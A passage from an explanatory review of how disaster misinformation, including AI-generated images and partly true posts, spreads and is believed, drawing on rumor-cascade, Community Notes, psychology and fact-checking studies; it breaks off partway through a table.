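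Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods* reports on a later study of four false rumors, two from Boston and two from Sandy, including the claim that Sandy had flooded the New York Stock Exchange. Between 86 and 91 percent of active users spread the rumors, and nearly as many did nothing to correct them. "Active" presumably refers to people who tweeted about the rumors, since people who only read them would have left no record.

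### Partly true rumors on Twitter and Facebook

Vosoughi and colleagues worked on a much larger scale than any study of one crisis. They took rumors that six fact-checking organizations, including Snopes and PolitiFact, had published verdicts on, and traced the English-language tweets that spread them between 2006 and 2017. They grouped the tweets into cascades, each made up of an original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets, so a rumor that ten people tweeted independently has ten cascades. The data included about 126,000 cascades and 3 million people.

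Research has found that false rumors spread farther and faster than true ones. True rumors took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people and rarely reached more than 1,000, while the top 1 percent of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000.

Summaries usually leave out a further class. Vosoughi and colleagues converted every verdict to a scale from 1 ("False") to 5 ("True") and set aside the rumors with a score of 3, which Snopes labels "Mixture", as mixed. Their supplement gives figures for all three classes, and the percentages and averages below follow from its counts:

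| | False | Mixed | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumors | 1,699 | 259 | 490 |
| Cascades | 82,605 | 19,287 | 24,409 |
| Cascades with at least one retweet | 39% | 21% | 25% |
| Average people per cascade | 43 | 16 | 8 |
| Average of the logarithm of cascade size | 0.313 | 0.160 | 0.186 |
| People in the largest cascade | 46,895 | 23,228 | 1,649 |

Four out of five mixed cascades got no retweets, a slightly higher share than for true rumors. The fifth row uses a logarithm to reduce the influence of a few giant cascades. On that measure, mixed and true rumors are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of about 0.04, and false rumors are well ahead of both. But the largest mixed cascade involved 14 times as many people as the largest true one, and a few such outliers raise the plain average for mixed rumors to twice that of true rumors.

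The pattern also depends on the subject. Among political rumors, the logarithmic average was 0.188 for mixed cascades, 0.540 for false ones and 0.292 for true ones. Among other rumors, including those about disasters, it was 0.144 for mixed cascades, 0.199 for false ones and 0.119 for true ones, though the margins of error overlap. In both groups, people retweeted partly true rumors less on average than plainly false ones, which gives little support to the idea that a grain of truth helps a falsehood spread.

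The article's best-known number, that falsehoods were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted, also involves the mixed class. According to the supplement, the statistical model behind it coded veracity as 1 for a false rumor and 0 for anything else, so it compared false tweets with true and mixed tweets combined.

All this is only indirect evidence about anchored fabrications, because a mixed verdict doesn't show that a claim was built on a real event. Fact-checkers rate the claim itself, and the claim that a shark is swimming down a street in New Jersey is false even if the hurricane is real. Most anchored fabrications with a striking false detail would therefore be classed as false, along with wholly invented events. The mixed class would contain posts that make several claims, some of them true. Its boundaries are also the least certain. The six organizations agreed in 95 to 98 percent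 of cases, and whenever they disagreed, one had chosen "mixture" and another "mostly true" or "mostly false". Vosoughi and colleagues also checked their main result on 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had examined, but they counted only true and false cascades, so this second sample provides no evidence for or against the figures for mixed rumors.

The supplement also splits false rumors into seven topics. Natural disasters were the smallest topic, with 1,318 cascades, and those cascades had the lowest average size, 0.137 on the logarithmic scale against 0.540 for politics. The largest reached 1,631 people. The margin of error is wide (0.073), and the low average may reflect which disaster rumors fact-checkers took up as much as the rumors themselves. Still, false disaster rumors also had the second-shortest retweet chains on average, and the supplement contains no evidence that false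 news about disasters spreads unusually well.

A few years earlier, *Rumor Cascades* (Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) found a different pattern on Facebook. The study followed photos that users had reshared in July and August 2013 and that had at least one comment linking to a Snopes article. True rumors averaged 163 shares per upload and false ones 108. The study labeled 29 percent of the Snopes rumors in its list "maybe" true, a group that mixes partly true claims with claims Snopes couldn't settle. The Snopes category "Fauxtos", which covers doctored images and real photos with fake backstories, comes closest to misattributed media. Photos in this category were common but averaged only 61 shares.

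Vosoughi and colleagues point out that true and false rumors on Facebook hardly differed in depth, the number of reshares in a chain. True rumors were shared more, but the researchers consider this inconclusive because the sample was smaller, it missed the rise of false news after 2013, and more shares don't necessarily mean deeper, broader or faster spread. True photos may also have been shared more because more people saw the first copy. Organizations and public figures, posting through Facebook pages with large followings, started 63 percent of the true cascades but only half of the false and "maybe" ones.

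### AI-made posts on X

None of these datasets contains much AI-made material, because it was rare before 2023. Community Notes made it possible to study this material, since note writers often say that AI made the picture. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected all the notes that raters had found helpful between January 2023 and January 2025, which covered 82,076 misleading posts. They used a language model to identify notes that referred to AI-generated content, and found them on 6,024 posts, or 7.3 percent.

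On average, the AI posts received 40 percent more impressions (times X showed the post to someone), 48 percent more likes and 17 percent more reposts than the other misleading posts. Those gaps could come from other differences between the posts. For instance, a larger share of the AI posts carried pictures or video, and 19 percent were about entertainment, against 10 percent of the others. So Drolsbach and colleagues fitted a regression that held constant the topic, tone, type of media, month, and size and age of the account. It estimated that AI posts got about 16 percent more reposts, 19 percent more likes and 12 percent more impressions than otherwise similar posts.

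AI posts did this even though the accounts behind them had fewer followers on average (596,000, against 882,000 for the others) and were more than a year younger. This suggests that a striking, easily made picture can partly make up for a smaller audience.

The language model rated 77 percent of the AI posts as having low believability, compared with 62 percent of the others. About 6 percent of each group had high believability. People may spread AI joke pictures without believing them, but the ratings don't show that this is true of AI fakes in general. Before the model rated anything, Drolsbach and colleagues told it that users had flagged every post as misleading. Three human coders mostly agreed with the model when they compared posts in pairs, so the ranking is probably sound, but it doesn't show how many of the people who liked a post at the time thought it was real.

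The sample may also have made AI posts look less convincing than they are, because it contains only posts with notes that raters of differing views found helpful. An AI picture convincing enough to divide the raters would be missing from it.

### Virality share

Chrysidis and colleagues built a broader dataset, CONVEX, from posts and notes on X. They began with 1.8 million notes, written between January 2021 and January 2026, whose writers considered a post misleading, whether or not raters ever agreed. They kept the notes that mentioned an image or video and downloaded the posts, except those that X or the user had since removed. They classified the posts as miscaptioned, edited or AI-generated by combining a list of telltale phrases in the notes with the output of a language model that was also given the picture, and settled disagreements by majority vote. When they checked 600 posts by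 hand, they agreed with 87 to 95 percent of the labels, depending on the class. AI-generated media made up 16 percent of the images and 13 percent of the videos.

To measure spread, Chrysidis and colleagues add up each post's reposts, likes and replies, and call a post viral if its total is in the top 1 percent for that month among posts of the same medium. They then compute a virality share:

V = (a class's share of the viral posts) ÷ (that class's share of all the posts)

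A value of 1 means that a class is as common among viral posts as it is overall. In a hypothetical month with 2,000 flagged images, about the right size for the dataset, AI made 320 of them, or 16 percent. The viral images are the top 1 percent, or 20 images. If five of them are AI-made, AI's share of the viral images is 25 percent, and V is 25 ÷ 16, or 1.56. With four, V would be 1.25, and with six, 1.88. Because a single post changes V this much, the monthly values vary widely and only the averages are of much use.

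The average for AI images over the whole period is in fact 1.56. CONVEX gives these values by class, along with the record of how the notes fared:

| | Virality share | Median hours to first note | Chance that raters agree | Notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Images** | | | | |
| Miscaptioned | 0.91 | 9.4 | 28% | 67% |
| Edited | 1.02 | 8.5 | 30% | 71% |
| AI-generated | 1.56 | 11.7 | 31% | 69% |
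| **Videos** | | | | |
| Miscaptioned | 0.97 | 9.1 | 30% | 71% |
| Edited | 1.13 | 9.8 | 30% | 71% |
| AI-generated | 1.25 | 11.3 | 36% | 81% |

AI posts have a high virality share, but multiplying each class's virality share by its overall share suggests that AI made only about a quarter of the viral images and a sixth of the viral videos. Miscaptioned media accounted for more than half of the viral images and nearly three-quarters of the viral videos.

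How viral a post seems also depends on whether one counts likes or reposts. In the data of Drolsbach and colleagues, users liked misleading posts 823 million times and reposted them 115 million times, so a total of the two consists mostly of likes. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI posts draw likes, while miscaptioned posts draw more reposts and replies relative to their likes. An AI picture of a rescued child may collect many likes from people scrolling past it. It is less clear whether it also reaches more new people through reposts, although the 16 percent advantage in reposts suggests that it does to some extent.

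### Later notes, easier agreement

AI media got their first note two to three hours later than most other media, but once they had one, raters agreed more often. Raters agreed when enough of them with differing views reached the same verdict on at least one note, even if the verdict was that the note was unhelpful. The difference is clear for video, at 36 percent against 30, but small for images, and raters agreed as often on edited images as on AI-generated ones. The evidence that raters settle AI cases easily therefore comes mostly from video.

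Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI media contain visible flaws and that note writers can cite detection tools or chatbots, which gives raters something definite to agree on. With a miscaptioned clip, somebody has to find the original, and raters then have to accept that it is the same footage. Some of the agreement may come from the subject matter rather than the flaws, because notes need support from both sides and AI posts may be less political. In the data of Drolsbach and colleagues, 39 percent of AI posts were about politics, against 47 percent of the others.

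For a disaster, the delay could matter more than the agreement. Starbird and colleagues cite an earlier finding that half of all retweets come within an hour of the tweet and three-quarters within a day. A first note after 11 hours arrives after a typical post has had most of its retweets, and the note still has to collect ratings before readers see it. The Sandy pictures would have left time for a note because they spread little for 12 hours before the jump, but the rumor about Tripathi would not have.

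Raters may agree on less than it seems, because accepting that AI made the picture of Black River Hospital doesn't establish the hospital's condition.

### Whether the event was real

Both datasets from X contain only posts that somebody flagged, which alone can make one kind of post look more viral than another. Suppose users post 1,000 AI images and 1,000 miscaptioned ones, and 10 of each go viral. Other users write notes on all 20 viral posts because everybody sees them. They also write notes on 10 percent of the remaining AI images, which few people notice or mind, and on 20 percent of the remaining miscaptioned ones. The dataset then holds 109 AI images and 208 miscaptioned ones. AI images make up half of the viral posts but 34 percent of the dataset, which gives them a virality share of 1.45 even though both kinds spread equally well.

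Nobody has shown that small AI posts on X escape attention, though the later first notes on AI media fit that idea. Visible flaws could instead make small AI posts easier to flag, in which case the true advantage of AI media would be larger than the measured one. Friggeri and colleagues tried to correct for the same problem on Facebook. In cascades of more than 10,000 shares, which were almost certain to attract a link to Snopes, they found 3.0 links per 1,000 shares for true rumors, 3.5 for false ones and 3.7 for the "maybe" group. They used those rates to estimate how many small cascades they had missed. A similar correction for AI, edited and miscaptioned media on X would show how much of the measured difference in virality is real.

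The second gap is that neither dataset records whether the event in a post took place. CONVEX would count both the smoke at the Pentagon and the wrecked hospital in Jamaica as AI-generated. Drolsbach and colleagues sorted posts by topic, but their list, which includes politics, health, sports and satire, has no category for disasters. The data therefore can't show whether real or invented events account for the higher virality of AI posts. The other studies here don't separate the two either, because the crisis studies contain only real events and the fact-checked rumors mix real and invented ones.

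Coders could add the missing label to CONVEX, because the text of a note often makes clear what happened and what didn't. They could mark whether the event named in each flagged post about a storm, flood or earthquake had occurred when the post went up, then compare the two groups within each class of media. They would need the time of posting as well as the name of the disaster. Otherwise they would group a clip of Melissa "in Jamaica" from 27 October with one from the 29th, when the storm had already hit.

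## How a true core makes a false detail believable

Counts of posts and reposts measure how far a falsehood spread, but not whether anyone believed it. To test belief, researchers can show some people a false statement with something true beside it, show others the false statement alone, and ask both groups how true it seems. Psychologists have looked for three ways the true part might make the false statement more believable. Readers may trust a speaker who has just said something accurate, mistake familiar words for true ones, or treat a picture as evidence. Readers also have a good reason to find a false detail more likely when the disaster was real.

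### The chance that a street is flooded

All the numbers in this example are invented. A town has 200 streets. Its river overflows on one day in 500, and each time it floods 60 of the streets, or 30 percent. On any other day, a burst pipe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flooding a given street. For someone who has heard no news, the chance that a particular street is under water today is

(1/500 × 0.30) + (499/500 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.0007

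or about 7 in 10,000. Once that person learns that the river has overflowed, the chance is 30 percent, more than 400 times higher.

Somebody posts that the street is flooded. How much the post should change the reader's belief depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the post is if the street is flooded than if it is dry. If the ratio is 3, people are three times as likely to post the claim about a flooded street as about a dry one. The post should not change the reader's belief at all if the ratio is 1.

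| What the reader knows | Chance before the post | After a post with ratio 3 | After a post with ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the river | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| The river overflowed | 30% | 56% | 30% |

Most of the claim's credibility comes from the news about the river. A reader who has heard that news already gives the claim a 30 percent chance, even if the post is worthless as evidence. Without the news, even a fairly good post would leave the claim very unlikely. The reader is right to reason this way, and a fabricator takes advantage of it. By Allport and Postman's formula, the flood also makes rumors more likely, because nobody yet knows which streets are dry.

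The reader can still make the mistake of counting the river's overflow as evidence twice. Someone abroad who has heard about the overflow and invents a flooded street has no information that the reader lacks, so the post deserves a ratio of 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 30 percent. A reader who takes the post for a report from the scene raises the estimate to 56 percent. A fabricator who picks streets at random will also be right three times in ten, much as the fake picture of Black River Hospital showed a hospital that the storm had damaged. A real hurricane does little to make a shark in a hotel pool believable, because that is rare even in a hurricane.

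### Trusting the speaker

Ion Pacepa, a Romanian officer who spent 27 years in Soviet-bloc intelligence, wrote that a disinformation story should always have a "kernel of truth" to lend it credibility. Barchetti, Neybert and colleagues (2022) tested a version of this idea in *The Half-Truth Effect and Its Implications for Sustainability*, using social media posts that joined two statements with "therefore". One post went from the true statement that sustainable practices may be costly for businesses to the false one that sustainability means choosing the environment over people. The researchers first had 383 students judge 61 statements so that they could use ones that liberals and conservatives rated alike.

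In the first experiment, 287 people each read one post and rated its truthfulness and honesty on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages:

| | Second statement true | Second statement false |
|---|---|---|
| **First statement true** | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| **First statement false** | 4.1 | 4.0 |

People rated a half-false post that opened with the truth almost as highly as an entirely true one, and the difference could easily be due to chance. When the false statement came first, the rating fell to 4.1, and the true ending did little to raise it.

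People rated the post as a whole, so it is less clear that anyone believed the false half. The word "therefore" may also explain why the order mattered. When the false half came first, the post drew a conclusion from a false premise, so people may have been judging a bad argument rather than the facts. Few disaster posts argue like this, and a caption that puts a storm's name on a clip, for example, doesn't draw a conclusion.

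The second experiment used posts about genetically modified food, with 425 participants. It also measured how profound people found meaningless sentences such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The half-truth effect appeared only among those who were least impressed by these sentences. Their average ratings were 3.3 and 3.1 for posts with a true opening and 2.2 and 2.4 for posts with a false one, all below the middle of the scale. For everyone else, the order made no detectable difference. Barchetti and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who are easily impressed accept true and false openings alike. The effect seems to depend on noticing that a false opening is false, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that half-truths work on the gullible.

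Barchetti and colleagues thought that a true opening makes the writer seem credible, but they didn't measure credibility. Szegofi came closer to testing this in a doctoral thesis at the Central European University, working with Oana Stanciu and Christophe Heintz. In three experiments with 817 people, they paired implausible claims with accurate statements on the same topic. On a scale from 1 to 6, people rated the implausible claims 2.69 on average when they stood alone and 3.33 when the same speaker had also made accurate statements.

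Further comparisons narrow down the cause. Implausible statements of the same length gave no boost, so a longer message wasn't enough. The accurate statements also raised belief in the opposite of the implausible claims, so people can't have been treating them as arguments. When a different speaker made the accurate statements, the boost disappeared and the average was 2.41, which is the best evidence that trust in the speaker was responsible. The effect remained when people could bet up to 10 pence on a claim and triple it if they were right. They bet 70 percent of the time with the accurate statements present and 65 percent without.

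Order made no difference in these experiments, which conflicts with the half-truth result. Szegofi's participants rated the implausible claim itself, with no "therefore" before it, which is closer to what matters after a disaster. The average rating of 3.33 was still just under the midpoint of 3.5, so the accurate statements made people less sure that a claim was wrong but didn't convince them that it was right.

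*Dressing-up disinformation*, the preprint on the same experiments, adds that sensible readers should behave this way. A stripped-down version of its model shows why. Suppose a listener gives a chance k that the speaker knows the subject, and otherwise assumes that the speaker is guessing and is right half the time. The speaker then asserts something. The likelihood ratio of that assertion is

(1 + k) ÷ (1 − k)

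because a speaker who knows the subject asserts only true things, while a guesser is equally likely to assert a true or a false one. Start with k at one half and a claim that the listener gives a 25 percent chance. If the speaker simply asserts it, the chance rises to 50 percent. If the speaker has first said one thing the listener knows to be true, k rises to two-thirds and the claim ends at 63 percent. After two true statements, k is four-fifths and the claim reaches 75 percent. The listener reasons correctly throughout, but the model leaves out the possibility that the speaker is lying.

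This mechanism probably helps an ordinary anchored fabrication less than it seems to. Everybody knew that Hurricane Melissa had hit Jamaica, so saying so doesn't distinguish people who know from people who are guessing, and k doesn't change. Readers would have more reason to believe a single invented bridge collapse from an account that had posted accurate wind speeds and road closures for two days. This is an inference from the model, since none of the experiments used disasters. Hameleers's *Covid-19 disinformation* reports a German experiment on stories about the pandemic, which suggests that closeness to the facts may matter even without such a record.

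A false detail can also seem more believable after a more blatant falsehood. Scientific American's *How Blatantly False Headlines Can Distort What We Believe In* describes five experiments with nearly 5,500 participants. People who saw blatantly false headlines became more likely to believe unrelated falsehoods that were more ambiguous. Someone who has just seen a fake image of sharks in a hotel pool might therefore find a fake photo of a cracked bridge more believable. This effect doesn't depend on a true core, so it would also help a modest falsehood that is entirely invented.

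### Familiar words

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, even when it is false. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) combines 182 studies with 31,184 participants and reports a small average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. A common explanation is that people process a repeated statement more easily and mistake that ease for truth. If familiarity with part of a statement had the same effect, the words "Hurricane Melissa" would make the claim that followed seem a little truer.

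McLennan (2023) tested this in three experiments for a University of Waikato thesis, *How do people assess the truth of partially-familiar claims*. In the first, 292 people rated how interesting they found 40 trivia statements, spent ten minutes on visual puzzles, and then judged a second set of 40 statements true or false. Ten of these were repeats, ten were new, and twenty shared only a part with a statement from the first set. For example, someone who had read that the Nile flows northwards might now read that the Nile is the longest river in Asia.

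People judged repeated statements true more often than new ones, by 25 percentage points. They judged partly familiar statements true no more often than new ones, and one kind slightly less often. McLennan wondered whether people had remembered the originals and noticed the mismatch, so the second experiment, with 208 people, lengthened the gap to nearly three days. The third, also with 208 people, showed partly familiar statements alongside either only repeated statements or only new ones, in case people needed a consistent comparison. Repeated statements again had an advantage, 15 points in the second experiment and 13 in the third, but partly familiar ones had none.

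The thesis explains this with the theory that a statement feels true when the ideas in it are already linked in memory. Reading about the Nile makes the Nile familiar but doesn't link it to Asia's longest river. Disasters are different, because most people already connect hurricanes with torn roofs and flooded streets. The Waikato result counts against the idea that a familiar name alone helps a false detail, but not against the reasoning about the river. The experiments used trivia, and half of the statements in each test were partly familiar, which McLennan thinks may have made familiarity less noticeable.

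People may be more likely to believe a statement that contradicts an earlier one if some time has passed since they read the original. McLennan describes a 2017 experiment by Silva and colleagues in which people read, for instance, that most accidents at work happen on Mondays, and later read that most happen on Fridays. People tested immediately rated the altered statements less true than new ones, but those tested a week later rated them truer. If this carries over to disasters, someone who read an accurate list of closed roads on the day of a flood could accept a garbled version the following week, when only the road names still seem familiar.

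### Pictures that seem to be evidence

Even a picture that proves nothing can make a claim seem truer. In *Nonprobative Photographs (Or Words) Inflate Truthiness* (2012), Newman and colleagues showed people celebrities' names and asked them to judge quickly whether a claim that the person was alive, or dead, was true. Some names came with a photo of the celebrity at work, which didn't show whether the person was still alive. When people didn't know the celebrity well, the photo made them more likely to judge the claim true. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) think the best-supported explanation is that a photo makes a claim easier to think about. Their example is the claim that the liquid metal in a thermometer is magnesium, shown with a picture of a thermometer.

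An AI-generated picture of a disaster usually goes further, because it shows what the caption claims. Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) studied pictures of this kind in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. They wrote a false headline to match each of 20 photorealistic AI images, then added 20 real news photos with true headlines. The images showed animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. For each pair, 212 participants rated from 0 to 10 how surprising and realistic the image was and how much evidence it gave for the headline. They then went through all the pairs again and rated how much they believed each headline.

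For false headlines, each extra point people gave an image for realism went with 0.36 more points of belief in the headline, and each extra point for evidence went with 0.29 more. How surprising the image was made no difference. By these figures, if somebody gave one image 8 for both realism and evidence and another image 4 for both, their belief in the first image's headline would be about 2.6 points higher. That is a large gap, since average belief was 4.14 for false headlines and 4.81 for true ones.

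But the same people rated both the images and the headlines, so those who already found a story plausible may have judged its picture more realistic for that reason. Guo and colleagues also had no group that saw the headlines without images, so they couldn't measure how much a picture adds. A separate group of 150 people, who hadn't rated the images first, believed the false headlines slightly more, at 4.41. Looking closely at a picture may make people slightly less likely to believe a false headline, though Guo and colleagues call this result preliminary.

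The false headlines described invented events, so a convincing picture can evidently be associated with belief even when there is no real disaster behind it. After a real disaster, people might believe a less convincing picture, because those who have already seen genuine footage of flooded towns know roughly what a flood looks like and have good reason to expect more such images. This experiment didn't test that possibility.

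### Added flames in California

The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 gave AI fabrications a real setting. Elhosary, Issaka and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Crisis or Misinforming the Public*, collected 83 posts on X whose images or videos fact-checkers had identified as AI-made. In 23 of them, or 28 percent, someone had used AI to add flames or other elements to an authentic scene. Another 32 were realistic scenes made by AI, 20 had exaggerated realism, and eight falsely showed public figures making statements. Many viewers failed to notice that the burning Hollywood sign in one picture had an extra L.

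Elhosary and colleagues read the first hundred comments on each post, 8,300 in all, and judged that 81 percent treated the visual as misinformation. The rest treated it as information about the fires, and a few asked whether the fires were still burning.

This is weaker evidence of a sceptical public than it seems. Fact-checkers had already picked out every post in the sample, and some commenters learned that a picture was fake from a Community Note or a reply. The researchers classed the purpose of 35 of the 83 posts as imagining the disaster artistically, a category they used only for posts that openly stated that AI had made the work. People who were taken in may also have been less likely to comment than people who wanted to warn others. Elhosary and colleagues didn't report reactions to the real scenes with added flames separately, so the study doesn't show whether the authentic background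 made them more convincing.

The comments suggest that people can like a picture they know to be false. The researchers classed 35 percent of comments as positive, and 81 percent treated the visuals as misinformation, so at least 16 percent must have been positive about visuals they treated as misinformation. So Amy Kremer's attachment to the fake picture of the crying child wasn't unusual.

### Lies inside true accounts

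If liars sounded different, a reader could catch a fabrication by its overall tone. Loconte and Kleinberg (2025), in *When lies are mostly truthful*, looked for such differences in embedded lies, their term for false statements inside a largely true account. They asked 1,042 people to write truthfully about something that had happened to them in the past two years, and to write a version with lies that would gain them something. Each person then marked the lies. A typical deceptive account contained about five, which made up a third of its words.

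One participant, whose car had been hit from the side by a driver who ignored a stop sign, was asked to inflate the insurance claim. The deceptive version keeps the dog, the traffic, the stop sign and the elderly driver, but adds that the participant's mother was thrown sideways and badly hurt her leg. Nearly half of the lies in the study drew on the writers' own experiences, so even the invented details were often based on something real.

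The wording of the two versions barely differed. Honest accounts had slightly more references to other people, and deceptive ones had slightly more words about thinking and remembering. The best of several programs trained on the accounts told honest from deceptive ones 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. A program from an earlier study had been 79 percent accurate on other sets of true and deceptive statements. On these mixed accounts, its accuracy fell to 56 percent, and it classified 65 percent of the deceptive ones as truthful, up from 22 percent in its original test. It still recognized honest accounts almost as well as before, so Loconte and Kleinberg concluded that the true material was hiding the lies. Accounts with more lies were somewhat easier to catch.

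The programs analyzed stories by people who had lived through the events, whereas many people who fabricate disaster stories have never been near the place. A post about a flood is also usually much shorter than these accounts, which averaged around 140 words. But the difficulty should be similar wherever most of a message is accurate, because a verdict on the whole message averages the true sentences with the false one. In the insurance story, only the claim about the mother's leg is worth checking, and a doctor's record would settle that better than analyzing the driver's writing.

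## How fact-checking handles a claim that is partly true

To find the one false sentence in a mostly accurate post, a fact-checker has to check its claims separately. *Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) draws on studies of newsrooms to describe nine stages of professional fact-checking, from monitoring public debate to correcting a verdict after publication. Automated systems cover only some of these stages. But both people and programs that check a post claim by claim have to choose the post, split it into claims, retrieve evidence, judge each claim and combine the judgments. The true part of an anchored fabrication can lead to errors at every one of these steps.

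Suppose a river floods a town overnight, and this invented post appears in the morning: "The river burst its banks last night and peaked at 5.8 meters. The sports hall is taking people in. The north road is under water, so leave by the East Bridge, which is open." It contains five single claims:

| Single claim | Truth |
|---|---|
| The river overflowed last night | True |
| It peaked at 5.8 meters | True |
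| The sports hall is open as a shelter | True |
| The north road is under water | True |
| The East Bridge is open | False: engineers closed it at dawn because the flood had damaged a pier |

Anyone who believes the post may drive onto a damaged bridge. The true claim about the north road adds to the danger, because it gives drivers a reason to try the bridge.

### Choosing the post

Fact-checkers can't examine everything, and the claims they choose differ from those people ask about. X users can reply to a post and ask Grok, the platform's AI assistant, whether the post is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 of these requests from January and February 2026 and used a language model to sort Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Grok gave a clear true or false verdict on 19,042 posts that weren't themselves replies, and it judged 51.4 percent of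 them true. If Grok was right, about half of these posts were accurate, even though people had doubted them enough to ask.

Grok is not always right. Wack and Warren gave a sample of the posts to a second AI system, Perplexity, which agreed with 84 percent of Grok's true verdicts and 80 percent of its false ones, excluding posts Perplexity couldn't settle. The two systems may share some mistakes. An earlier study they cite found that Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 58 percent of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59 percent). Counting each request instead of each post lowers the share of true verdicts to 46.9 percent, because posts that Grok judged false drew more requests. Correcting that figure with Perplexity's judgments raises it to 50.2 percent, so "about half" is a reasonable summary either way.

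Professional fact-checkers publish few confirmations. In a collection of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 organizations, 8 percent of the verdicts were "true". The share fell from 13 percent in 2015–2018 to 5 percent in 2022–2024. One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no, and 74 percent of its verdicts were "true". This suggests the low share elsewhere depends largely on which claims organizations pick, although Wack and Warren didn't test the reasons. On Community Notes, contributors can write a note explaining that a post is *not* misleading, but X's software never displays such notes. Contributors still wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the study.

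So people who doubt a real flood may not find a fact-check confirming it, much as viewers of the Hurricane Hunters' genuine video were left unsure whether it was real. People who ask Grok about the flood post have a different problem, because they get one answer about five claims. The study counted an answer as "true" if Grok affirmed the post with minor caveats. It also instructed Perplexity to judge only the central claim and ignore peripheral errors. The central claim of the flood post is presumably the flood, so a system following those instructions could call the post true without mentioning the bridge.

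X had displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok judged true. According to a language model that classified them, 64 of the notes did not dispute the central claim but objected to its framing, missing context, outdated information or a lesser detail. One note said "the core story is true" before correcting two facts. In such cases Grok and the note can both be right, and readers need the note more. But only 3.3 percent of the posts that people had asked Grok about displayed a note, and half of those notes appeared more than 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, which typically answered in about a minute.

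The 51.4 percent figure also leaves out the posts that Grok rated mixed, which were 20 percent of those it answered. These posts may be the closest thing in the study to fabrications built on real events. Perplexity judged the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 sampled mixed cases that it could settle. The same post can therefore count as mixed or true depending on the instructions.

Before starting a new check, fact-checkers also look for an old one that covers the same claim. Kekatos and colleagues point out that automated systems do this routinely, although there is no agreed test for whether two claims are the same. For example, if a program matched Full Fact's check of the fake picture of Black River Hospital to a later post saying that Melissa had badly damaged the hospital, it would label a true post false.

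### Splitting it into single claims

Yao, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Truth Discovery*, object to giving a whole post one label, because the label doesn't show which claim is false. They took Reddit posts that earlier datasets had marked as false information, all about Hurricanes Helene and Milton or the 2025 California wildfires. They had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, read each post's text, pictures, video frames, audio transcript and linked pages, and search the web for evidence on every claim it found. In a second pass, the model discarded any claim that the evidence didn't clearly show to be false.

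The model extracted 914 false claims from 521 hurricane posts (1.75 per post) and 557 from 390 wildfire posts (1.43 per post). Three trained annotators reviewed 300 claims from each disaster, and a majority agreed with the model that the claim was false in 98 percent of the hurricane cases and 99 percent of the wildfire cases.

These high scores cover only the claims that the model extracted. Yao and colleagues didn't measure how many it missed, because finding every false claim by hand would have cost too much. A model that caught a wrong casualty figure but missed a false claim about a closed bridge could still score perfectly. The instructions also told the model to extract false claims that a post only quoted or discussed, so the poster didn't necessarily believe them all. The averages show that disaster posts often contain more than one false claim. But because the model didn't list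 true claims, the study doesn't show how many accompanied the false ones, or whether the flood post's mix of four true claims and one false is typical.

Splitting a post into separate claims can also change its meaning. The table of five claims leaves out the words "so leave by", which turn a statement about a bridge into advice. Kekatos and colleagues reviewed 121 works and found no criterion for whether splitting a claim preserves its truth. They add that even a split that preserves truth may lose what the original wording implied.

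A single claim may also be too vague to check. Kekatos and colleagues use the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025", which leaves unclear which measure and which version of the statistics to use. "The East Bridge is open" is also too vague, since it was true before dawn and false afterwards, and a bridge can be open to pedestrians but closed to cars. Human fact-checkers settle such questions before they look for evidence, but Kekatos and colleagues found this step largely missing from automated systems.

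Whether splitting a claim improves the verdict depends on the material. *CREDENCE* (2026), an automated method for splitting claims, helped most with scientific statements that pack two or three facts into a sentence. With other material, the errors that each additional claim brings can offset the gains, and Kekatos and colleagues call the evidence mixed. *MisSpans* (2026) instead marks the false words inside a sentence and classifies the kind of falsehood, such as a distorted real detail or an invented one. Its annotators could do this because they had the real news story to compare with the fake one, but on the morning after a flood there may be no real story about the bridge yet.

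### Retrieving evidence

A search based on the whole flood post would return plenty of material about the river, and a gauge reading could confirm the figure of 5.8 meters. The only evidence about the bridge might be a notice on the council's website. The search can therefore return so much evidence for the true claims that a fact-checker misses the evidence against the false one.

Judging each part of a claim separately doesn't necessarily help. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports an experiment that judged each part against evidence gathered for the whole claim, on the grounds that journalists have only this kind of evidence. In the flood example, this would mean checking the sentence about the bridge against documents about high water. The experiment sensibly allowed the answer "unresolved" as well as true and false.

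That third answer matters after a disaster because a lack of reports is ambiguous. If a search finds no report that the bridge is closed, a careless checker may assume that it is open. Another may find no report that it is open and call the claim false. Kekatos and colleagues warn that automated systems often treat a lack of support as a refutation, and that a verdict means little if the search misses counter-evidence. They suggest that checkers state which sources they searched, and up to what time, since nobody can search the whole web.

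Searches that compare text with pictures have a further weakness. CLIP, an OpenAI model, converts a picture and a description into two lists of numbers and calculates how similar they are. A wrong detail ought to lower the score. If a photo shows a dog, "a dog on a skateboard" should match it less well than "a dog" unless there is a skateboard. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested this by measuring

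Acc = Pr[ s(I, A) > s(I, A⁻) ]

Here I is the picture, A a short correct description, A⁻ the same description with one plausible but wrong detail added, and s the similarity score. The accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct description scores higher, and a coin toss would give 50 percent. These are the results for 509 comparisons based on a standard collection of everyday photos:

| Model | All additions | Wrong object or attribute | Wrong relation |
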